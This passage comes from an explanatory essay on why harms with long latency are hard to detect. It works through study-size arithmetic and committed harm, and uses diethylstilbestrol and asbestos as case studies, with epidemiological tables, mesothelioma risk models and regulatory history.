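| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 in each group |
| 1 in 100 | 163,000 in each group |
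| 1 in 20 | 750,000 in each group |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others because it uses the rule of three and its 95% chance. The drug does the same amount of damage in every row.

A 2007 analysis of many trials linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to a 43% increase in the odds of a heart attack, from a starting rate of about 36 in 10,000. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a single trial would have needed about 30,000 people in each group to detect that increase.

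Delay increases the required study size more for common diseases than for rare ones. If only a tenth of the extra cases appear during the study, it needs ten times as many people for a very rare disease and about a hundred times as many for a common one, because the sample-size formula squares the difference in disease rates between exposed and unexposed people. A product that slightly raised the rate of heart disease thirty years later could do far more damage than DES and be much harder to detect.

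### How exposure grows during the wait

People keep using the product while researchers wait for evidence. If *u* new users start each year and *D* years pass between launch and effective action, *uD* people will have used it by then.

A hypothetical product gains 100,000 users a year and harms 1 in 1,000 of them after exactly 20 years. Tracing the cause takes another three years and banning the product two more, so *D* is 25 years. By the day of the ban, 2.5 million people have used the product, and 2,500 of them will eventually fall ill. Only 500 have done so by then, all of them users from the first five years. The other 2,000 cases are committed harm.

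That figure of 2,000 is *p* × *u* × latency, so it does not depend on detection delay or response delay. If regulators had banned the product on the day the first user fell ill, they would have prevented 500 cases and still faced 2,000. They could have reduced the 2,000 only by limiting the number of early users or finding evidence before any user fell ill.

Steady uptake is also an optimistic assumption, since successful products tend to attract more new users each year. If 100,000 people start in the first year, 200,000 in the second and so on, 32.5 million people will have started after 25 years.

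Picato gel had been authorised for more than seven years before the three-year study led to its suspension. British pharmacies dispensed about 32,450 packs in a single year near the end of that period. A study's length is only a minimum for *D*, because researchers also need time to set up the study, recruit patients and analyse the results.

### What can shorten the wait

High doses can make a harm more common, so that a smaller study detects it. This assumes that the harm depends on dose and that high doses don't cause a kind of damage that ordinary doses never would. But a high dose may not make the harm appear any sooner. Howard reports that greater exposure to carcinogens gives more people cancer, but that the few human studies do not show a shorter latency. In the formula, a high dose raises *p* but may leave *F(T)* at zero.

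**Early biological markers** are measurable changes that precede the harm or occur more often than it does. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) describes one of the best established, Hy's Law. Many drugs make liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, usually without lasting damage. The worrying sign is a rise in both enzymes and bilirubin, a waste product the liver normally clears, when neither a blocked bile duct nor another illness explains it. The liver has so much spare capacity for clearing bilirubin that a rise means extensive injury. Roughly one in ten patients with this pattern dies or needs a transplant.

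If a drug causes liver injury that is fatal or requires a transplant in 1 user in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing a case. A marker of this injury would appear in about 1 user in 1,000, so a trial of about 3,000 people would give the same chance of seeing it. Trials of the blood-pressure drug dilevalol found two people with the marker among about 1,000. The FDA did not approve the drug, and a study in Portugal, where it was on sale, later found fatal liver injury.

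The calculation assumes that the ten-to-one ratio holds for the new drug. Researchers know that ratio only because earlier drugs injured people, so this kind of marker can't help with the first case of a new kind of harm. A regulator who relied on the enzyme rise alone would reject safe drugs. That rise occurs in up to half of patients on tacrine, which does not cause severe liver injury.

Hy's Law mostly reduces the number of people a study needs, because this kind of liver injury usually develops within weeks or months. To shorten a study by years, a marker has to appear well before the disease. Picato may have had such a marker in the excess of benign skin tumours that a trial showed in 2017, about two years before the evidence of cancer led to a review. Regulators added the finding to the product information and left the gel on sale.

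Sensitive groups may suffer a harm more often or sooner than other users. Studying them helps only if researchers know who they are and the harm works the same way in everyone else. Sensitive groups can be hard to identify. According to the FDA guidance, for example, existing liver disease has not been thought to make liver injury from drugs more likely, though it may make the consequences worse. As of 2009, researchers had found no genetic or other trait that reliably predicted who would be severely injured.

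## Case reports and case-control studies: diethylstilbestrol

The vaginal cancer that DES causes affects about one exposed daughter in a thousand, usually some twenty years after birth. A study that followed exposed daughters from birth would have needed about 3,000 of them to be likely to include a single case. Doctors in Boston found the cause with eight patients, because they started with daughters who already had the cancer and looked for earlier exposures.

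### Why doctors gave DES to pregnant women

DES was the first synthetic oestrogen that worked when swallowed. Ibarreta and Swan cite an estimate that it is five times as potent as the strongest natural oestrogen in mammals. Nobody patented it, it cost little to make, and companies sold it under more than 200 brand names.

Oestrogen levels fall as a consequence of a failing pregnancy, but doctors in the 1940s believed that the fall caused miscarriages. In 1941 a doctor named Karnaky began injecting large doses of DES into the cervix of women who seemed about to miscarry, and he reported no harm to mother or child. The drug's best-known advocates were Olive and George Smith, who ran their studies in Boston. In *DES clinical experiment (prevention of late pregnancy complications), 1949*, they credited DES with fewer deaths among babies and with premature infants who were larger and more mature.

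UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018) quotes advertisements in which manufacturers claimed 96% success in preventing miscarriage and premature labour, and recommended diethylstilbestrol for all pregnancies.

In 1947 the FDA approved DES for preventing miscarriage before anyone had compared it with a placebo in a proper trial, because manufacturers did not yet have to prove that a drug worked.

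There were already hints that DES could affect a fetus. Researchers reported in 1939 that oestrogens disturbed the sexual development of unborn rats, and in 1945 Karnaky described newborns with darkened skin around the nipples, a sign that DES had reached them. Bernard Laplan, a doctor who believed in the treatment, wrote in 1948 that high doses might have latent effects on the child's reproductive system. He had no human case to cite, and the evidence that he was right came 23 years later.

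### The trial of 1953

William Dieckmann, who headed obstetrics at the University of Chicago, thought the Smiths' studies lacked adequate controls, according to Warsh (2023). He ran a randomised trial with a grant from the National Institutes of Health. *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?* (Dieckmann, Davis and colleagues, 1953) compared 840 women who took DES on the Smiths' dosing schedule with 806 who took an identical placebo. The women took the tablets for 15 weeks on average.

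DES did not reduce miscarriages, premature births, deaths of babies around birth or toxaemia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). Premature babies in the DES group were neither longer nor more mature than those in the placebo group. The team had enrolled pregnant women in general, so they repeated the analysis on groups chosen to resemble the Smiths' patients and still found no benefit.

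When Dieckmann's team presented its Chicago results at a meeting, George Smith said he wished he had given his own comparison group a placebo. He also said that he and his wife had excluded from their analysis every woman who miscarried before the fetus was viable. The second admission is more damaging, because a study that excludes miscarriages cannot show that a drug prevents them. Even so, Smith called the Chicago results inconclusive.

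Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, count four trials from the early 1950s, none of which showed that DES worked. One was in women with diabetes, which matters because a trial of mostly healthy women might miss a benefit for a few at high risk.

Davis, a member of Dieckmann's team, told the meeting that the team had wanted to know whether the drug was worth the time, effort and money. They had not set out to look for harm. Twenty-five years later, in *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol*, Brackbill and Berendes (1978) reanalysed the published numbers using methods that had been available in 1953, and concluded that DES had significantly increased miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns.

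This reanalysis is weaker evidence than the original finding of no benefit. Brackbill and Berendes already knew that DES was dangerous, and people who reexamine old data with a suspicion in mind can more easily mistake a chance difference for a real one. But the reanalysis was not needed to justify ending the use of DES in pregnancy, because the drug had no benefit and had been shown to cause tumours in animals.

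### Why doctors kept prescribing it

Use of diethylstilbestrol fell after the trials but did not stop. Brackbill and Berendes estimated that up to 2 million US pregnancies were exposed, and thought that a sizeable fraction of these exposures came between 1953 and 1971.

Doctors trusted what they had seen in their own patients. Testing Treatments' *Diethylstilboestrol* describes a British obstetrician who gave the drug to a woman with two previous stillbirths, who then had a living child. Many women with such histories have a healthy baby next time without treatment, so a doctor who prescribed DES to all of them would have seen a good number of apparent successes.

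Patients also asked for DES. Robinson and Shettles, two doctors who had found it ineffective, complained in 1952 that popular articles had praised the drug so often that it took "a courageous physician" to refuse it. In the Netherlands, the Queen's gynaecologist endorsed it.

Regulators could have settled the matter and did not. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, still rated DES as "possibly effective" for preventing miscarriage in the 1960s. Newbold (2010), in *Toxic Bodies*, a review of a history by Nancy Langston, reports that the FDA considered DES on three occasions and backed away each time under pressure from the drug and farming industries. (Farmers used DES to fatten livestock.)

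### Eight patients in Boston

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital treated seven young women for vaginal cancer. Most had clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a tumour of gland-like cells. The hospital had no earlier record of vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist, and Robert Scully, a pathologist, published the cases in 1970.

That paper was a *case report*, a doctor's description of one or more unusual patients. A case report can show that something strange is happening, but usually not why. Here, a clue came from one of the families. UChicago Medicine credits a mother who mentioned that she had taken DES and wondered whether it mattered, while the epidemiologist Dick Clapp recalls that a patient told her doctor about her mother's treatment.

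Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer tested the idea in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971) with a *case-control study*, which starts from people with a disease and compares their past exposures with those of similar people without it. They added an eighth patient from another hospital. As controls, they found 32 healthy women, four for each patient, born in the same hospital as her and within five days of her birth. They interviewed the mothers of all 40 women about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding, earlier miscarriages and breastfeeding.

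Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant. None of the 32 control mothers had.

Each patient and her four controls make a group of five, and in seven of the eight groups exactly one mother took DES. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that this mother was the patient's would be one in five in each group, and (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000, in all seven. UChicago Medicine gives a similar figure, less than 1 in 100,000.

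Chance was therefore not a serious explanation, but differences in recall were possible, since mothers of sick daughters may search their memories harder than mothers of healthy ones. Better recall could explain a modest difference, but hardly seven against none. Newbold also notes that doctors never told many women that they were taking DES, which would tend to hide a link.

A better objection is that doctors prescribed DES to women whose pregnancies were already in trouble, so the trouble itself might have caused the cancer. Bleeding and earlier miscarriages were more common among the patients' mothers, but they were less strongly associated with the cancer than DES was. Women had also bled and miscarried long before 1938, yet doctors had almost never seen this cancer in young patients. Ibarreta and Swan also plot one large manufacturer's sales of DES against diagnoses of the cancer 20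 years later, and the two curves rise and fall together.

A case-control study of this kind cannot give the risk to an exposed daughter, because the researchers choose how many healthy women to include. Herbst's team found only one case in hospital records covering 675 women treated with DES, and this was their one clue to the size of the risk. They were cautious about the cause and asked for more research, but they advised doctors not to give DES to pregnant women, which was the right advice because the drug did not work.

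### How quickly different countries acted

The paper appeared on 22 April 1971. A second case-control study confirmed the link within months. In November the FDA told doctors not to use DES in pregnancy but left the drug on sale for other purposes. Farmers kept giving it to livestock until 1979, and the last major US manufacturer, Eli Lilly, stopped making it in 1997.

Other governments had the same evidence and acted later. In 1974 the Dutch health ministry advised against using DES in pregnancy, and in 1977 France added a warning to the label. Reports describe use in Spain as late as 1983. Doctors in Mexico, Uganda and Poland were still prescribing DES to pregnant women in the early 1990s.

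The date Britain stopped using DES in pregnancy is unclear because its regulator gave the wrong one. In May 2025 a health minister told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Diethylstilbestrol* (2025), that the country's drug safety committee had written to all doctors in May 1973 advising against DES in pregnancy. *Government apologises to DES drug victims after ITV News investigation*, by Corker and Kilraine, reports that in September 2025 the regulator admitted that its account of a 1973 withdrawal was wrong and that use in pregnancy had continued until the 1980s. Britain's response delay was therefore about a decade, though officials had described it as two years.

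The number of British women exposed is just as uncertain. Ibarreta and Swan cite a 1974 estimate of 7,000 to 8,000 pregnancies, while Corker and Kilraine report that 300,000 women received DES, a figure that includes uses outside pregnancy. In June 2026 the government apologised "unreservedly" in a written answer (UK Parliament, 2026). The government has commissioned the University of Exeter to review the long-term evidence, including effects on later generations.

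### What happened to the daughters

Herbst set up a registry of the cancer in 1972. It held nearly 500 cases by 1981 and about 700 by 2014. Of these patients, 69% survived for at least 20 years.

To learn what other effects DES had, researchers needed *cohort studies*, which follow exposed people over time and compare their rates of illness with those of unexposed people. Hoover and colleagues combined three such studies, covering 4,653 exposed daughters and 1,927 unexposed women. Medical records or trial documents showed who had been exposed. The table gives the share of women affected by age 45, or by age 55 for the last three rows. A hazard ratio of 2 means that exposed women had twice the rate of unexposed women. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval.

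| Outcome | Exposed | Unexposed | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% | 2.4 (2.1–2.8) |
| Miscarriage before 14 weeks* | 50.3% | 38.6% | 1.6 (1.4–1.9) |
| Loss of pregnancy at 14–27 weeks* | 16.4% | 1.7% | 3.8 (2.6–5.5) |
| Ectopic pregnancy* | 14.6% | 2.9% | 3.7 (2.6–5.4) |
| Premature delivery† | 53.3% | 17.8% | 4.7 (3.7–5.9) |
| Pre-eclampsia† | 26.4% | 13.7% | 1.4 (1.1–1.9) |
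| Stillbirth† | 8.9% | 2.6% | 2.5 (1.3–4.5) |
| Death of a newborn† | 7.8% | 0.6% | 8.1 (3.5–18.7) |
| Early menopause | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.4 (1.7–3.3) |
| Precancerous changes in the cervix | 6.9% | 3.4% | 2.3 (1.6–3.3) |
| Breast cancer at 40 or older | 3.9% | 2.2% | 1.8 (1.0–3.2) |
| Clear-cell cancer | 0.1% | No cases | Not calculable |

*Among women who had been pregnant. †Among women who had given birth.

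Diethylstilbestrol (DES) was given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, but it made daughters exposed in the womb far more likely to lose their own pregnancies. For every 1,000 exposed daughters, DES caused about one clear-cell cancer and about 178 additional cases of infertility.

Most of these results are firm. The daughters in one of the three cohorts were born in Dieckmann's trial, which had randomly assigned mothers to take DES or not, so the mothers' medical histories cannot explain the difference between exposed and unexposed daughters. The results were similar in all three cohorts except for ectopic pregnancy, for which the trial daughters had the largest increase. Women with abnormal vaginal tissue, a sign of early and heavy exposure, generally fared worse than other exposed women. The women reported most outcomes themselves, but the hazard ratios were about the same for events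 before and after they learned of their exposure.

The breast cancer result is the least certain. Its confidence interval almost reaches 1, and a Dutch study found no significant increase. Hoover and colleagues also chose these 12 outcomes because earlier analyses of the same women had linked them to DES. Choosing outcomes this way tends to make borderline results look stronger than they are.

The cancer risk may continue past youth. White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, compared American women born in the DES years with women born earlier. They found about three times as many cases as expected at ages 40 to 49, and nearly twice as many at ages 60 to 64. The intervals are wide, and White and colleagues knew when each woman was born but not whether her mother took DES. Since most of the women were unexposed, the true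 increase among DES daughters could be much larger. The absolute risk is still tiny, at one or two cases per million women a year for most of these ages.

### Sons and grandchildren

Researchers have studied sons less than daughters. Several studies have found more genital abnormalities, such as cysts, in exposed sons. *Causes of Childhood Cancer* reports that a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, now supports a link to testicular cancer that doctors had long suspected.

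Effects on mental health remain uncertain in both sexes. In a follow-up of a British trial, *A randomized double-blind controlled trial of the value of stilboestrol therapy in pregnancy* (1983), family doctors reported psychiatric illness about twice as often in exposed sons and daughters as in unexposed ones. Hoover and colleagues found similar rates of depression and anxiety in exposed and unexposed women.

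The best evidence on cancer in grandchildren is mostly reassuring but still early. Titus, Hatch and colleagues (2024), in *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero*, asked daughters in the US cohorts about cancers in their own children. There were 66 cancers among 5,600 grandchildren of women who took DES and 50 among 3,042 in the comparison group. After adjustment for age and other differences, the hazard ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.45. A large overall increase in cancer so far is therefore unlikely, but this result is weak evidence about any single type.

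Titus and colleagues also surveyed granddaughters directly. Four exposed women and one unexposed woman reported borderline ovarian tumours, which gives a hazard ratio of 3.5 with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 32. The true effect could be anything from no increase to a large one. Most of the granddaughters were under 30 when they joined, and mothers passed on contact details for only about half of those eligible.

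The evidence on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is more worrying. *Effects of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals in the Brain* describes a 2018 study of 47,540 American nurses in which 7.7% of the grandchildren of women who took DES had ADHD, compared with 5.2% of the grandchildren of women who did not. Mice exposed in the womb pass on a higher risk of tumours to their offspring, so an effect on human grandchildren is plausible, but one observational study is not enough to establish it.

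### Would anyone have noticed the commoner harms?

Herbst's group found the link because of two unlikely circumstances. The cancer was so rare in young women that seven cases were hard to attribute to chance, and the patients were young enough that their mothers could still describe the pregnancies.

The cases were also clustered, partly because the Smiths' early work had made DES unusually popular at the Boston hospital where the cancers later appeared. Ibarreta and Swan argue that if the same seven women had gone to several hospitals, the link might never have been found. This is plausible, since each doctor would have seen one strange tumour and had nothing to compare it with.

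If DES had not also caused cancer, its more common harms would have been very hard to detect. Infertility and premature birth have many causes, and few women would have thought to blame a drug their mothers took 25 years earlier. National statistics would not have helped much either, because if 3% of a generation had been exposed, DES would have raised that generation's infertility rate from 15.5% to about 16%.

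Ibarreta and Swan think it unlikely that anyone would ever have identified these harms, though "ever" may be too strong. DES also left some daughters with a misshapen uterus or a narrowed cervix, and a fertility specialist who saw enough of them might have looked for a common cause. But most of the daughters did not reach childbearing age until the 1970s or later, and doctors would have kept prescribing the drug in the meantime.

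A small study could have detected these harms. At the infertility rates Hoover and colleagues found, following about 90 exposed and 90 unexposed women to age 45 would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For premature delivery, 25 women in each group who had given birth would be enough. The mothers in Dieckmann's trial had several hundred exposed daughters and several hundred unexposed ones, and records showed which mothers had taken DES. The Boston study gave researchers a reason to contact these daughters, and they began doing so four years later, in 1975.

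## Long follow-up of exposed workers: asbestos

Asbestos causes three main diseases. Over more than sixty years, doctors recognised first scarring of the lungs, then lung cancer, then mesothelioma. Many patients fell ill decades after first breathing the dust, so the strongest evidence came from studies of people who had started work twenty or more years earlier.

### From scarred lungs to cancer

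Lucy Deane, the factory inspector who warned about asbestos in 1898, relied on a microscope and some cases of lung damage that doctors attributed to the work. She did not know how many workers had been exposed and had no comparison group. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about an asbestos worker who had died with scarred lungs. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten people from one workroom, but Murray had no other evidence of this. Murray also said that factories were now taking more care to control dust, and he expected fewer cases in future.

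*Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* reports that American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon after 1918, when a medical journal described X-ray changes in 15 exposed people. *Mortality among workers exposed to asbestos at the shipyard of Genoa, Italy* recounts that in 1924 the *British Medical Journal* published the case of a woman who had died at 33 after working for 17 years in an asbestos textile factory.

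The British factory inspectorate then made the first proper survey, in which Merewether and Price (1930) examined 363 asbestos workers and found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. Gee and Greenberg report that the disease affected 66% of those who had worked for at least 20 years and nobody who had worked for less than four. This gradient was good evidence that the dust caused the disease. The true toll was probably higher, because the survey missed workers who had left sick or died.

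Pathologists began to report lung cancers in people with asbestosis in the mid-1930s. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge thought that about 12% of asbestosis patients might develop the cancer, and they produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled chrysotile (white asbestos). Germany made the cancer a compensable disease in 1943 according to the same review, or in 1942 according to *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* (Baur, 2018). British doctors remained unsure. *Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung* (Cureton, 1948) still described the question as open, because there were few asbestos workers and few published autopsies.

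In 1955, a small cohort study by the epidemiologist Richard Doll linked asbestos work to lung cancer. Doll traced 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in dusty parts of a British asbestos factory, and compared their deaths with the number expected from national death rates. Thirty-nine had died, against 15.4 expected. Eleven of them, all of whom also had asbestosis, had died of lung cancer, against 0.8 expected. At national rates, the chance of that many lung cancer deaths would be about one in a billion.

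Researchers could link mesothelioma to asbestos without a comparison group, because the disease is so rare in people who have not been near asbestos. In South Africa, Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960) described 33 patients with mesothelioma of the lining of the lung and asked where each had lived and worked. All but one had probably been exposed to crocidolite, or blue asbestos. Some had never worked with it but had lived near the mines, in some cases as children.

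Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964) showed that the danger extended to people who merely used asbestos products. They used union records to trace 632 insulation workers in the New York area who had entered the trade before 1943. These men installed insulation on building sites, where their exposure was lighter and less regular than in a factory. Of the 632, 255 had died by the end of 1962, compared with about 195 expected. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with 6.6 expected.

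Only four of those 255 deaths were from mesothelioma, so it looked like a minor part of the problem. A later study of the whole North American insulation workers' union found that the disease caused more than 10% of deaths among men who had started the work at least 30 years earlier.

### Why the cancers appear decades later

The standard model of mesothelioma risk is based on a study of 17,800 union members followed from 1967 to 1979. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* (Peto, Seidman and Selikoff, 1982) analysed their deaths, including 236 from mesothelioma before the age of 80. Comparing men who had started work at different ages showed that the risk depended on the time since first exposure and hardly at all on age. If the cancer came late because ageing bodies lose their defences, men who started at 40 should have developed it sooner after first exposure than men who started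 at 20, but they did not.

The usual explanation is that a cell must undergo several rare changes before it becomes cancerous. Asbestos seems to cause an early one, and the others then happen by chance at a roughly constant rate. If a damaged cell needed only one more change, the yearly risk would stay constant. If it needed two more, cells one change from cancer would build up steadily, and the yearly risk would rise in proportion to time. With three more, the risk would rise with the square of time, and with four more, with the cube.

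Peto and colleagues fitted this formula to the deaths:

annual death rate = *b* × *t*ᵏ

Here *t* is the number of years since first exposure. The fitted power *k* was 3.2, and *b* was 4.37 × 10⁻⁸ for men who started work between 1922 and 1946. The formula gives an annual death rate of 0.6 per 1,000 men after 20 years, 2.3 after 30, 5.8 after 40 and 12 after 50. The rate rises about ninefold each time *t* doubles.

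A curve of the same shape fitted groups of workers with very different exposures. Heavier dust or a more dangerous fibre raised *b*, so more men died, but *k* stayed about the same, and therefore so did the timing of the deaths.

The curve also explains why starting young was so dangerous. By the model's estimate, 15% of insulation workers who started at 20 would die of mesothelioma before age 80, compared with 7% of those who started at 30 and 3% of those who started at 40. Older recruits were at lower risk because they had fewer years left in which to develop the cancer, not because they were more resistant to asbestos.

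Peto and colleagues report that excess lung cancer, by contrast, rises sharply within about ten years of intense exposure in middle age, which suggests that asbestos also acts on a later stage of that disease. This may be one reason researchers established the lung cancer risk first.

The exact power is uncertain, and Peto and colleagues preferred to say "between 3 and 4". The formula also predicts too many deaths in the first 15 years. A version in which the risk is zero for ten years and then rises with the square of time fits the early years better and the later ones equally well. *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* cites a 50-year study in which the risk of mesothelioma in the lining of the lung stopped rising after 40 to 45 years. These differences hardly matter for the first few decades but matter a good deal for forecasts of the sixth.

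Average latencies can mislead in the other direction, because early studies miss the slowest cases. In South Korea, where heavy use of asbestos began in the 1970s, an early study put the mean latency of mesothelioma at 22.6 years. *The characteristics of asbestos-related disease claims* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2018) found a mean of 34.1 years among workers whose claims officials approved between 2011 and 2015. It also cites a Japanese study of 607 patients with a median of 43 years and a maximum of 81. These averages are probably higher because more time had passed, so doctors could see more of the slow cases.

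### What a ban can still prevent

The risk goes on rising after exposure stops. *Exposure to Amosite-Containing Ceiling Boards in a Public School in Switzerland* gives a version of the model, developed from one by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for exposure that lasts *d* years. Once *t* is greater than 10 + *d*:

annual death rate = *K* × *f* × [(*t* − 10)³ − (*t* − 10 − *d*)³]

*K* depends on the type of fibre, and *f* is the concentration of fibres in the air. The first cube gives the risk if exposure had continued, and subtracting the second removes the risk that the later years would have added.

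Suppose that a man works with asbestos from the age of 20 to 30 and a ban then ends his exposure.

| His age | Years since exposure stopped | Annual risk, compared with age 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 20 | 7 |
| 60 | 30 | 19 |
| 70 | 40 | 37 |

If he had gone on working with asbestos until he was 60, his figure at age 70 would have been 64. The ban therefore cuts his risk at that age by only about 42%, even though it removes three-quarters of his exposure. It fully protects someone who has not yet started work. Most deaths in the first decades after a ban will be committed harm, so counting them is a poor way to measure whether the ban is working.

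The crocidolite mine at Wittenoom in Western Australia, which closed in 1966, is an extreme case. According to *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*, doctors reported the first mesothelioma among its former workers in 1960 and the second in 1969. By the end of 2008 there had been 329 known cases, all but one of them identified after the mine closed.

### Forecasts and later counts

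Past asbestos exposure largely determines future mesothelioma deaths, so epidemiologists can forecast them decades ahead. In *The European mesothelioma epidemic*, Peto, Decarli and colleagues (1999) used deaths in Western Europe from 1970 to 1989 to estimate the risk at each age for men born in each period, then projected those risks forward. They expected annual deaths among men to rise from 5,000 in 1998 to about 9,000 in 2018 and then fall, totaling about 250,000 over 35 years.

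They tested the method on data from the early 1990s, which they had left out of the analysis. It predicted 9,686 deaths from cancer of the lining of the lung among men aged 45 to 84 in seven countries, and the actual number was 9,672.

The long-range forecast for Britain was less accurate, at about a third too high. Peto and colleagues predicted 1,750 male deaths a year from cancer of the lining of the lung in 2015–19. British doctors code many mesotheliomas under other headings, so the forecast implied about 1.6 times as many mesothelioma deaths, or 2,800. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports an actual average of 2,107 a year in 2012–2020 in *Mesothelioma Statistics for Great Britain 2024* (2024).

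The predicted timing was much better. An earlier British analysis had put the peak around 2020, and deaths have since begun to fall. HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain 2026* (2026) reports 2,146 deaths among men and women in 2024, down from an average of 2,508 a year in 2011–2020. Men's deaths fell first, and HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025) suggests this may be because shipyards, which employed mostly men, eliminated heavy exposure before the construction industry did.

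The 1999 paper had identified a likely source of error. Men born after about 1935 had much less exposure in middle age than older men, so their risk might rise less steeply. Deaths in the early 1990s could barely test this, because most of these men were still too young. Predictions from a model based on deaths up to 1989 were almost exactly right for the early 1990s but about a third too high for Britain more than 25 years ahead.

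A 1997 forecast that US mesothelioma cases would peak before 2000 and then fall quickly was less accurate. AirQualityNews' *Mesothelioma deaths rise despite decades of asbestos controls* describes a University of Miami study of 1990 to 2023, which found that diagnoses and deaths were still rising. The American population has also grown and aged, so the rise does not mean that the risk at a given age has increased.

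Asbestos-related diseases together still kill around 5,000 people a year in Britain, more than 25 years after the decision to ban asbestos, according to *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026) by UKATA, an association of asbestos trainers.

### How the dust rules of 1931 reassured people

Britain's 1931 rules followed directly from the survey by Merewether and Price. They were designed to prevent asbestosis by requiring factories that made asbestos products to control dust. They did not cover the people who later cut, fitted and removed those products in shipyards and on building sites.

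Less dust meant less asbestosis, even though inspectors rarely enforced the rules, so it was easy to believe that Britain had dealt with asbestos. Doll's study seemed to support this view, because every man with lung cancer also had asbestosis. It was therefore reasonable to hope that a factory without asbestosis would be free of the cancer too. Doll concluded that the risk had fallen as men spent less of their working lives in the old, dusty conditions.

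But his study could provide very little evidence about the new conditions. It included only men with at least 20 years' work, and nearly all of them had started before 1931. When he published, the first men to start under the rules were only in about the 23rd year since their first exposure. By the formula of Peto and colleagues, a man's yearly risk of mesothelioma at that point is about a twelfth of what it will be in the 50th year since exposure began.

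Asbestosis had also been killing workers before cancer could appear. Kennaway and Kennaway report in *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung* that workers who died of asbestosis in England and Wales between 1939 and 1944 had spent an average of only 15 years in the job. Few such workers lived long enough to develop a cancer that takes 35 years to appear. When dust levels fell, more workers survived asbestosis and remained at risk of mesothelioma. The fall in asbestosis was a real improvement but a poor indicator of whether the remaining dust was safe.

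Even after there was evidence that asbestos caused cancer, British hygiene experts still based the numerical limit they proposed for chrysotile in 1968 on the risk of scarring. Gee and Greenberg say that the new regulations of 1969 also ignored cancer and the users of asbestos products. In *The Precautionary Principle*, a review of their work, Kazan-Allen says the underlying error was to take the long gap before illness as evidence that there was no harm.

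### Suppressed evidence and real disputes

Some of the delay in responding was deliberate. From 1936, American asbestos companies paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they controlled publication. By 1943 the laboratory's director had found lung tumours in most of a small group of mice. He thought the result should be checked in a better experiment, because the strain of mice might have been unusually prone to tumours. The laboratory's findings appeared in 1951, but the companies had the tumour results left out, so other researchers had no chance to repeat the experiment.

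Baur, a specialist in occupational medicine and a severe critic of the industry, describes similar conduct in Germany. Manufacturers sponsored scientific articles, had some of them ghostwritten, and gave the federal health agency 2.5 million marks for research that supported their position. They also kept labels warning of cancer off asbestos products until 1996. German asbestos consumption doubled in the 1960s and 1970s, after the main cancer studies had appeared. Some trade unions also opposed restrictions because their members feared for their jobs.

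By the 1990s, most experts agreed that chrysotile, which made up most of the asbestos sold, could cause mesothelioma, but they disagreed about how often. Peto and colleagues describe a study of Quebec chrysotile miners in which most of the 38 mesotheliomas were attributed to contamination with another mineral, tremolite. Few workers had breathed chrysotile alone, so neither side could easily prove its case. It was reasonable to argue about the relative danger of different fibres, but this was a weak argument for continuing to sell chrysotile, which also causes asbestosis and lung cancer.

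Governments often banned other types of asbestos before chrysotile. Taiwan prohibited blue and brown asbestos in 1997, but Wu, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Transnational Dynamics Amid Poor Regulations*, found no obvious effect on consumption, probably because the country mostly used chrysotile. Taiwan banned all asbestos in 2018, 37 years after it first set a workplace limit, but companies could keep using it until their existing permits expired.

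Germany banned asbestos in 1993. The European Union adopted a ban in 1999 that took full effect in 2005, and South Korea followed in 2009. Canada, a major exporter, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. Wu and colleagues count Taiwan as the 62nd country with a national ban.

### The American ban of 1989 and the ruling against it

EPA started work on a ban in 1979 and reviewed more than a hundred studies. In July 1989 it ordered companies to stop making, importing and selling almost all asbestos products, in three stages ending in 1997. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, at a cost of $450–800 million.

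Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. Their main objection was that EPA had not shown the ban was the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, as the Toxic Substances Control Act, the US law on industrial chemicals, required. EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation, and had not worked out what labels or stricter workplace limits would achieve.

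The court also thought that parts of the ban cost too much. EPA's own figures implied that banning asbestos pipe would cost $43–76 million per life saved. The agency had also not properly examined the substitutes, some of which were suspected of causing cancer. There was credible evidence that asbestos-free replacement brakes might cause more road deaths.

One of the court's two criticisms about latency was that EPA had discounted each life from the date of exposure, when it should have used the date of injury. This makes a large difference for slow diseases. At a discount rate of 3%, chosen here for illustration, a death 35 years after exposure counts as only 0.36 of a death today.

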